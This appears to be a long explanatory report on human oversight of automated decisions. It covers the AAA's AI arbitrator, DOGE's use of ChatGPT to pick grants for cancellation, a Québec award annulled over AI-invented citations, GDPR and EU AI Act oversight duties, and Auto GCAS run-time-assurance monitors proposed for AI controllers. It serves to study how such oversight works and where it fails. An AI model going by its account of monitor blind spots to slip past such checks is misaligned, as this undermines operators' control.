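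Amanda Renteria, who runs the civic technology group Code for America, recommends trying new systems in small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. This approach could well have caught the Arkansas cuts early. It would have worked less well for Robodebt, because the department wanted debts to rise sharply and would have seen a rise as a sign of success. A pilot also helps only if somebody has the authority to stop the programme when the results are bad, and in Australia the pilot results went no further than a draft briefing.

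### Grants cancelled with ChatGPT's help

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and cultural projects, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over US$100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, helped choose them. Bloomberg Law's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the lead DOGE investigators admitted under questioning that they used ChatGPT to search for grants related in any way to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to identify grants for termination.

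The agency's acting chair, who had the power to cancel grants, signed the notices and so formally approved every cancellation. He relied on information from subordinates, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. She found that they violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to end the funding. She also strongly criticised how DOGE had used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026).

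The ruling does not prohibit agencies from using AI to help with such decisions. Its main grounds would probably also have applied if DOGE staff had compiled the list by hand. The ruling matters for supervision because the chair's signature did not make the cancellations lawful. A statutory right to human review might not have helped the grant holders, because the government could have cited the signature as evidence of review.

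The government cancelled the grants all at once, and the American Council of Learned Societies, the American Historical Association, the Modern Language Association and the Authors Guild sued on the grant holders' behalf. They obtained a ruling 13 months after the notices went out. Robodebt's recipients got their letters one by one, and income averaging continued for more than three years after the national launch.

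## AI-drafted arbitration awards and the legal duty to involve a human

The acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities signed cancellations that other people had chosen, and a judge later ruled the cancellations unlawful. A decision signed by an arbitrator is much harder to challenge. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a neutral person decide it privately. The decision, called an award, is normally binding, and courts will enforce it without checking whether the arbitrator got the law right.

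In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, introduced an "AI arbitrator" that drafts the award for a person to review and sign. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes two layers of human oversight: the parties check the AI's understanding of their case, and then a human arbitrator confirms or revises the outcome.

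### From claim to signed award

The procedure below follows the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, and the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers both the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, any arbitration goes ahead in the traditional way. By agreeing, both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision".
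2. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider nothing else.
3. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. A party can object, for example because of bias, and the AAA then removes that person.
4. The AI summarises the case, and the parties check the summary and comment on it.
5. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, and confirms the list of issues for the AI to analyse.
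6. The AI analyses the issues and drafts an award, including any damages and costs.
7. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs it. Afterwards, she can correct only clerical and calculation errors.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties see the AI's summaries of their submissions but never its analysis or draft award. They can therefore correct the summaries but not the AI's reasoning. Suppose a builder claims $40,000 for extra work under a contract that requires written notice, and the builder gave notice by email. The AI's summary mentions the email, so both parties approve it. If the draft award then wrongly treats email as insufficient notice, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake.

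She is much better placed to do so than most of the reviewers in the earlier cases, because she has the whole record, which is small, and can rewrite every word. Her time is more limited, since the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments and steps 5 to 7 must all fit into that period. At a hypothetical rate of $400 an hour, the whole filing fee would pay for just over six hours of her time, even if the AAA kept none of it.

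### Projected savings and missing results

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises cost savings of 35 to 45% and awards 20 to 25% sooner. It gave the same figures in a leaflet on 8 October, nearly four weeks before the launch (American Arbitration Association, 2025). Law360 (2025) called them expected savings in December. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributes them to "early testing", while the product page now calls them "early results".

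The original figures can't have come from real cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA may have completed cases since then, but it has published no measurements to replace those figures.

The projections are also inconsistent. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports the AAA's estimate that the AI arbitrator would shorten a case that usually takes 60 to 75 days to between 30 and 45, a reduction of 44% when comparing midpoints. A reduction of 20 to 25% would shorten the same cases only to between 45 and 60 days.

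Even finishing in 45 days requires the parties to file early. The respondent's first answer and the three main submissions can each take ten business days. With five more for the award, the total is 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting time for comments on the summary. The AI can't shorten the time the parties take to file.

For supervision, the more important figure is how often the arbitrator changes the draft, which the AAA has not published. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* noted in March that the AAA had also issued no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator should review the submissions and the draft. Outsiders can't easily find out how often arbitrators change drafts, because the proceedings are confidential and the parties agree never to call the arbitrator to testify.

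### When a decision is a person's own

Many judges sign opinions that their clerks drafted. A judge who knows the facts and the law and agrees with the draft has still decided the case. A better test than whether she wrote every sentence is whether the result depended on her judgment, meaning that she would have noticed and changed the draft if the evidence had pointed the other way.

In April 2026, a Canadian court annulled an arbitration award over AI-generated reasoning. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. The case did not involve the American Arbitration Association's system. A care provider in Québec and the association representing it had claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the claimants had missed a 90-day deadline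 in the contract.

The provider argued that the deadline was unlawfully short. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the Superior Court refused to consider whether the arbitrator had been wrong about this, because an application to annul an award is not an appeal. But the arbitrator's reasoning rested on legal authorities that he had added to those supplied by the parties, and these did not exist or belonged to unrelated cases. The court concluded that he had probably handed part of the decision to AI. The parties had chosen him to decide in person, so he had broken the agreed procedure, and the court annulled the award.

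The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the award could have survived if the arbitrator had checked the authorities, or if the false ones had been a minor part of his reasoning. The false citations also exposed him. An arbitrator who signs an unread draft that cites only real cases gives up just as much of the decision, but there are no false citations to reveal it.

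The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guidance is stricter than the AAA's procedure in one respect. It advises arbitrators not to use AI for legal analysis or for applying law to facts if this could influence the decision. The AAA's AI arbitrator does both, which the AAA justifies by the parties' consent. Arbitration Matters agrees that parties may entrust some or even all of the decision to AI, though they would then have very limited grounds for annulment.

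American law is less settled. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a party challenged an award over the arbitrator's alleged use of ChatGPT, and a federal court dismissed the challenge for lack of jurisdiction. David Horton, a law professor quoted there, doubts that a single invented citation would be enough to overturn an award under federal law. In January the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. According to *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, 2026), the International Chamber of Commerce is about to issue a protocol that keeps the decision with the arbitrator.

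### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions, including those about loans, jobs and benefits. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

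The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole. If a bank's clerk approves each refusal that its software recommends, the bank can claim a person made the decision. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect most uses of AI to fall outside the protection for this reason.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, arguing that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

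The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's final step had counted, Article 22 would have applied to neither company, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank, which did not know how the score worked, would have had a person involved.

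The judgment's test is what determines the result, which is a much better test than whether a person appears somewhere in the process. It doesn't settle how much reliance on a score is too much. A lender that rejects 99% of people with low scores is clearly drawing strongly on the scores, but one that rejects 60% may be using the score as one consideration among several.

By the same reasoning, an AI's draft award could itself count as the decision if arbitrators nearly always signed it unchanged. But Article 22 would rarely help the parties to a construction dispute, because it protects individuals and most of those parties are companies. An individual builder who agreed to the process might also have given explicit consent.

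The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the United Kingdom's version of the rule. It generally permits significant decisions made solely by automated means, which the old rule prohibited with some exceptions, but keeps tighter restrictions on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about any significant, solely automated decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

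The act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so in principle an organisation can't avoid the safeguards by adding a token human review. But human intervention now often comes only after the decision, when the person affected asks for it. Robodebt showed that many people never reply to an official letter.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

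Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output
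- stop the system

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. Together, these duties cover four of the five conditions for supervision fairly well. They don't mention the fifth, time, although oversight could hardly be effective without it. Time was the first condition to fail in Spain's blackout.

The European Commission's draft guidelines confirm that having a person review a system's output does not exempt the system from the high-risk category if that person can't in fact overturn the output.

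Awareness of automation bias is harder to guarantee. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. An inspector can confirm that a hospital trained its staff to resist the bias, but not that they will resist it when they are busy.

Annex III of the act lists as high-risk AI systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, as well as systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". The AI arbitrator would fit this description if the AAA offered it in the EU. Akin Gump advises parties to check whether the act applies to them before they agree to use the AI arbitrator.

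The annex also covers safety components used in managing road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in supplying electricity, gas, heating and water. A learned controller that protected Spain's grid could qualify, but the relays that tripped in 2025 would not, because they contained no AI. A person would be too slow to override such a controller during a cascade. Article 14 partly allows for this by requiring oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it covers neither autonomous drones nor target lists.

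None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

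The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Waiting is reasonable, since a company can't easily prove compliance without a standard. But Bauer points out that, for another year, contracts are almost the only place to settle whether a human fallback is real.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

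All these rules assume that a person with the power to correct a machine will usually improve its decisions. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested this assumption in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They recruited 554 people online and showed each one short profiles of 25 criminal defendants from real American cases. The participants estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. One group saw only the profiles, and the other also saw an algorithm's estimate. Green and Chen scored the answers against what each defendant had gone on to do.

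People who saw the algorithm's estimate scored about 4% better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. When they departed from its estimates, they reduced accuracy on balance. They were also poor judges of their own accuracy and the algorithm's. When the algorithm gave them reason to raise their estimate of the risk, it influenced them about a quarter more strongly for Black defendants than for white defendants.

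The participants were members of the public, whereas a judge can draw on training, experience and a hearing. Studies of real judges give more reason to expect independence from software, but not to expect better results from using it. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found that judges in Virginia adjusted their sentences in response to risk scores but often departed from the recommendations, partly because they had other aims. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

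In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received an algorithm's advice in some cases but not in others. The advice did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail. However, the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, so in this court, signing off on its recommendations without really reviewing them would have made the decisions worse.

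These results are consistent with a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred experiments, which Wilson and colleagues cite. It found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy when the AI was better than the people and improved it when the AI wasn't. People often can't tell when they are right to disagree with the AI, and the better the AI is, the less often they are right.

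Arithmetic shows why. Manheim and Homewood's product of coverage, detection and remediation counts the errors that a reviewer corrects, but leaves out those she introduces. Suppose she reads every draft award and corrects 40% of the wrong ones. Her review reduces the number of wrong awards only if she spoils fewer correct drafts than she repairs:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of drafts that are wrong, d is the share of wrong drafts that she corrects, and f is the share of correct drafts that she makes wrong.

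| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Wrong drafts she corrects | Share of correct drafts she can spoil before review does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

If the AI arbitrator improves, its human reviewers will have to be more careful about overruling it, while getting less practice at finding its mistakes. Some errors matter more than others, so a reviewer who reliably caught the worst awards would be worth having even if she made a few minor ones worse.

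As with the approval rates for coding agents, the rate at which arbitrators change drafts wouldn't by itself show how well they review them. The AAA could also plant errors in draft awards for old cases and count how many its arbitrators correct. It has plenty of cases to use, since it trained the system on more than 1,500 past awards.

### "Humanwashing" and the value of a named decision-maker

Green drew a broader conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight anyway makes matters worse because it helps to "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can adopt a poor system on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, then blame that person for the mistakes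 they miss. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting it, and to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works.

In the Dane County trial, the judge did better than the algorithm, which is a reason to be less pessimistic than Green about what people can do. Green's demand for evidence is still justified, because without the trial nobody would have known that the judge did better.

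Wilson and colleagues extend the criticism to companies. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", to describe mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look safe without showing what that person contributes. They also object to the word "loop". In a robot's control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back to the machine, whereas a loan decision or an award usually goes to the person affected and nothing comes back. They advise asking what effect the human has on the decision and what evidence there is for it.

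The AAA's marketing is open to the charge of humanwashing. On its website, the AAA lists "100% Human Judgment" among the benefits of the AI arbitrator and denies that the AI makes decisions on its own, but under its rules the parties consent to the AI's preliminary decision. However, the human arbitrator can rewrite the award, and she helps define the issues before the AI drafts anything. Neither the charge nor the value of her review has been proven, and only the AAA has the data to demonstrate that value.

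Green was writing about governments that impose algorithms on people, so the argument applies less strongly to two construction companies that choose a cheap, quick decision and accept a higher risk of error. The choice will be less free if large contractors write the process into their standard terms, or if the AAA extends it to consumer and employment disputes, as it expects to.

The American Arbitration Association's main defence is that a human arbitrator brings legal judgment, professional responsibility and accountability that AI lacks (*Introducing the AAA AI Arbitrator*). This defence can hold even if she catches few errors. A named arbitrator must disclose conflicts of interest, and the parties can object to her. She owes them a duty to decide impartially, and if she breaches it, they have a specific complaint to bring to court. In Québec, the award was set aside because a particular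 arbitrator had owed the parties his own decision.

The AAA's rules weaken this defence considerably. The parties agree that neither the association nor the arbitrator can be held liable for anything connected with the case. Arbitrators commonly have such protection in ordinary cases, but the parties in those cases know who did the reasoning. If an arbitrator signed the AI's draft without reading it, the losing party would have no draft to compare with the award and no right to question her. The AAA could fix much of this by keeping a record of each draft, what the arbitrator changed and how long she spent on it, and giving that record to any court that hears a challenge.

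## Automatic ground-collision avoidance: a machine that intervenes last

Many American fighter jets carry software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). While the pilot flies, the software constantly checks whether the jet can still avoid the ground. Just before it is too late, it takes the controls, pulls the jet up and returns control to the pilot. When an arbitrator reviews an AI's draft award, the roles are reversed, with software doing the work and a person checking it.

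### Pilots who cannot react

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover when the jet was at 12,500 feet, then at 11,000 and 9,000. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

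The instructor saw the danger and knew how to respond, but he could only shout at the unconscious student. Hard turns drain blood from the brain and can make pilots black out. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), pilots who black out this way are incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover. At the student's rate of descent, a jet would fall more than 24,000 feet in those 27 seconds.

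Pilots who are awake can also lose track of which way is up. The inner ear gets used to a steady turn, so a pilot in cloud may not feel the aircraft banking. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 pilot who, in June 2020, was concentrating on a display while his jet rolled almost upside down and dived at about 600 mph. Auto GCAS took over at 13,520 feet, and the jet ended the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground.

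Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which a pilot unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the collision-avoidance system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

### Predicting the escape

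A simple alarm could project the jet's current path and sound when that path met a hill. But fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so the alarm would sound far too often. Auto GCAS instead predicts whether an escape would still succeed, and repeats the calculation throughout the flight:

1. It finds the jet's position from GPS and inertial navigation, which tracks the jet's own movements.
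2. It looks up the terrain ahead on a stored digital map and makes a profile of the highest points.
3. It predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g.
4. If that escape path, with a safety margin, would touch the profile, the software carries out the manoeuvre.
5. It releases the controls as soon as the jet is going to clear the terrain.

An engineer described the profile and the constant recalculation in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre, although another might work better in a particular valley. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and that pilots trust this one because it matches their own training.

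The designers also had to decide how late the software should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how many more seconds the pilots could have waited and still cleared the ground with the escape manoeuvre. They chose a limit of 1.5 seconds based on the results. If the software takes over with less than that remaining, an attentive pilot would already have pulled up, so the takeover doesn't count as a nuisance.

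Because the system acts so late, it also leaves all the ordinary flying to the pilot. This should prevent much of the loss of skill that Bainbridge saw in operators who only watch a machine.

A conscious pilot can override the manoeuvre or add to it. The student in Arizona came round during the recovery and pulled harder, but nobody supervised the takeover while he was unconscious. People had supervised it beforehand, when they chose the manoeuvre and tested when it would start.

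### Why preventing collisions comes third

The high-level requirements for Auto GCAS are, in order of precedence, to do no harm, to not interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues list examples of each.

- To do no harm, the software must not injure the pilot or make the aircraft uncontrollable. It may not act during aerial refuelling, when the jet is flying too slowly, or when a system it relies on has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt it.
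- To avoid interfering, it has to stay inactive during landings. The pilot can switch it off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying.
- To prevent collisions, it must start the manoeuvre when the predicted escape path meets the terrain and its margin.

The system puts preventing collisions last among its priorities because a false pull-up can do harm. It can be dangerous, for example while the jet is connected to a tanker. During development, one pilot also said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, and then it would not prevent any collisions. Having an off switch made pilots trust the system more.

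The Navy developed a similar system for its older F/A-18 Hornets. It warns the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that the squadrons made 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025, including 16 to check that the system wouldn't give false warnings or pull up unnecessarily over desert and mountains. They found only minor anomalies, and the Navy planned to start installing the system in 2026. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that newer Super Hornets and Growlers will get Auto GCAS as well.

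The Air Force had taken much longer. According to Air Combat Command, Auto GCAS was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the programme was halted over data on crashes by disoriented pilots. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme and found inconsistencies in the report behind that decision. The system entered service in 2014, but the Air Force could not install it on older F-16s with analogue flight computers, which had no software to modify.

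### Lives saved and a known failure

By April 2022, the Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in 12 F-16s. The three F-22s, which have one seat each, bring the total to 16 people. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, perhaps because the page is older.

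Counting a save requires a judgment about what would otherwise have happened. In 2016 an F-22 pilot over the Gulf of Mexico was descending at 9,400 feet a minute without realising it. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, less than ten seconds from the water, and he pulled up himself. The Air Force Safety Center counts this as a save because he would probably not have noticed in time. Lockheed Martin, relying on a separate Pentagon analysis, counts only the Alaska case of the three involving F-22s. The F-22's system is simpler than the F-16's and uses a fixed minimum altitude, set by the pilot, instead of a terrain map. Popular Science reports that Lockheed Martin lacked the data for its usual analysis.

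AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. The list of saves can't confirm this, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

On 6 May 2023, an F-16 took off into thick cloud in South Korea and lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds later. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the failure corrupted the navigation data, but the main horizon display kept moving and gave no sign that it was wrong. The pilot became disoriented and descended until he could no longer recover. He ejected 710 feet above the ground and suffered minor injuries, and the $29 million jet was destroyed.

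Auto GCAS is designed for this kind of disorientation, but the same loss of power had disabled it. Keeping it running on false data might have been worse, because with the wrong horizon it could have rolled the jet upside down and pulled it into the ground. The "do no harm" rule requires the system to disengage when its inputs fail, even though a pilot may need it most when instruments are failing.

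### The general design

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple verified controller takes over when a complex one is about to take the system out of a safe region. In the most common form, the Simplex architecture, engineers divide the system into four parts. The table adds an invented example, a car driven by a neural network.

| Part | F-16 with Auto GCAS | Invented car |
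|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | The pilot | A neural network |
| Backup controller | Roll level and pull up at 5 g | Full braking |
| Monitor | Compares the escape path with the terrain map | Compares the stopping distance with the distance to an obstacle |
| Switch | Passes on the pilot's commands or the escape manoeuvre | Passes on the network's commands or the brakes |

The primary controller can be as complex as its designers like, because the proof of safety depends only on the other three parts. The designers can also retrain the network without verifying those parts again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller and see the backup as an addition to that confidence.

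The alternative is to show that the primary controller is safe by itself, which is very hard for a neural network. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident of that from flight data alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying non-stop would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

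### The safe-set rule

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states with the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The car is still in the constraint set, which contains every state in which it has not hit the wall. But it will hit the wall, so it is outside the smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup can keep it from ever hitting the wall.

The monitor allows an action only if the backup can still keep the system within the safe set afterwards. If x is the current state, u the proposed action and F(x, u) the state that follows, the rule is:

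apply u if F(x, u) is in the safe set; otherwise apply the backup

If the system starts in the safe set, it never leaves, however bad the primary controller's proposals are, provided that the model F is accurate. Each permitted action ends in the safe set by definition, and the backup stays in the set if it starts there.

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), brakes at 4 m/s² and takes half a second to respond.

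stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

stopping distance = 20 × 0.5 + 400 ÷ 8 = 60 m

The monitor must therefore act at least 60 m from an obstacle. The distance depends heavily on speed and grip.

| Speed | Braking | Monitor must act by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 4 m/s² | 17.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 4 m/s² | 60 m |
| 30 m/s | 4 m/s² | 127.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 2 m/s² (slippery road) | 110 m |

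A real monitor checks at intervals, so it has to predict whether the car will still be able to stop safely at the next check. If it checks every tenth of a second, a car 63 m away at a steady 20 m/s will be 61 m away at the next check, which is still safe, so the monitor would permit that speed. If the network instead commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car will be just under 61 m away but will need 61.7 m to stop, so the monitor would apply full braking.

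### Applying the method to learned controllers

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and its primary controller is a person. But *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly.

Aircraft that could use it are already flying. F-16s that the Air Force has modified for autonomy were flying autonomous systems tests in Florida in June 2026. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, plans to use these jets to test multiple AI agents in live flight.

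Switching suddenly to a backup suits a rare emergency, but an AI pilot may fly close to its limits for much of a mission. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) brings a more gradual method, control barrier functions, to the VISTA F-16. A barrier function h measures how far the system is from the edge of the safe set. The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the primary controller wanted, subject to a limit on how quickly h may shrink:

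rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

In the car, h could be the spare distance, meaning the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. If k is 0.5 per second, a car at a steady 20 m/s uses up its spare distance at the same rate, which the rule allows only while at least 40 m of it remain. The filter would therefore begin to slow the car 100 m from the obstacle, gently at first, whereas the switch would brake fully at 60 m. The filter gives a smoother ride but interferes earlier.

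*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) also uses barrier functions, here to avoid unnecessary pull-ups. It reports that no unclassified study yet offers a complete ground-collision avoidance design that avoids nuisance activations, stays within the aircraft's physical limits, adapts in real time and could be certified by regulators.

A backup can also protect a controller during training. In reinforcement learning, a network improves by trial and error, and some errors would wreck a real machine. Engineers can discourage dangerous actions with penalties or block them with a run-time filter. When Hobbs and colleagues wrote, researchers were still working out how best to include such a filter in training.

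This work consists of tests and design studies, whereas Auto GCAS has been in service for more than a decade. The theory is the same whether a pilot or a network proposes the action. But a network might reach the boundary far more often than a pilot does, which would give any flaw in the monitor more chances to matter.

### Where the guarantee ends

Engineers must be able to define the safe set, which is easiest for a single stationary hazard, such as a mountain. Other aircraft move, and avoiding one hazard may send the aircraft towards another. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. A system with a separate monitor for each hazard may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

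The sensors and the model must also be accurate. If the car's sensor overstates the distance by 5 m, the monitor triggers the brakes 55 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 23 km/h. If the monitor assumes a dry road but the car can decelerate at only 2 m/s², the impact is at 51 km/h. A larger margin protects against both errors but causes more unnecessary braking.

Finally, the system needs a safe fallback. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle at a safe height and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. The fallback also has to be safe for everyone else, unlike the protective disconnections that spread across Spain's grid.

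The monitor and backup also need checking, which is a good reason to keep them simple. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because it adds cost and parts that can fail.

### Why law has no collision boundary

Auto GCAS can compute its boundary because a collision depends on geometry. The heights of the jet and the terrain are both measured in feet, the system can use physics to predict the jet's path during a pull-up, and everyone agrees on whether a jet has crashed.

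No such measurements can establish that a target is lawful. Even when an object is clearly military, an attacker must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor measures military advantage, and two honest commanders may weigh it differently. The attacker may also lack relevant facts. In Minab, a computer could have calculated exactly where the missiles would land, but the calculation would not have shown that the building had become a school.

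Some legal requirements can be written as exact checks. Software could refuse to raise a welfare debt unless it had the person's actual income for every fortnight, which would have stopped Robodebt's averaging. But whether a builder's email counts as written notice may depend on the wording of the contract, how the parties behaved and what earlier courts decided. A learned model could estimate the answer, as a classifier estimates whether a coding agent's command is dangerous, but it would make some errors and would lack a calculated boundary like the one Auto GCAS uses.

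It's also hard to find a fallback as dependable as levelling the wings. Holding fire is usually the safe choice in a planned attack, but not for a Patriot crew facing a real missile. A welfare agency that suspends a payment while it investigates may leave someone without food, but if it keeps paying, that person may have to repay the money later.

An army can still program a partial boundary, such as a ban on strikes within 500 m of any listed school. Software can enforce that distance as exactly as Auto GCAS enforces its margin above the terrain. But the ban would protect only schools that someone had listed correctly, and nobody had done that for the school in Minab.

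## Which sectors are most exposed

Auto GCAS protects one pilot from one well-understood danger. Comparing it with welfare debts or target lists takes a common measure. Exposure is the harm that can occur before anyone able to stop it notices. In its simplest form it is a product:

exposure = harm per hour × hours until someone able to stop it notices

A slow system can be as exposed as a fast one. A fault that cuts off 500,000 people within a minute affects about as many people as a program that sends 20 false bills an hour for three years.

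Noticing a problem helps only if the person who notices it can act, and exposure doesn't measure whether they can. The compliance officer who warned her managers about Robodebt had no power to halt it, and most of the unlawful debts came after her warning had reached the head of the department.

### Six properties that raise exposure

Each of these properties either adds to the harm or delays the moment when somebody can stop it.

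- Little time to intervene: the harm is complete before a person can work out what is happening.
- Irreversible effects: a later correction does nothing for the people already harmed.
- Correlated failure: one cause makes many units fail together.
- Unreliable communications: the person who could stop the system can't see what it is doing or can't reach it.
- Errors that are hard to see: a wrong result looks like a right one.
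- Affected people who cannot object: the people with most reason to raise the alarm don't know about the decision, or nobody has to listen to them.

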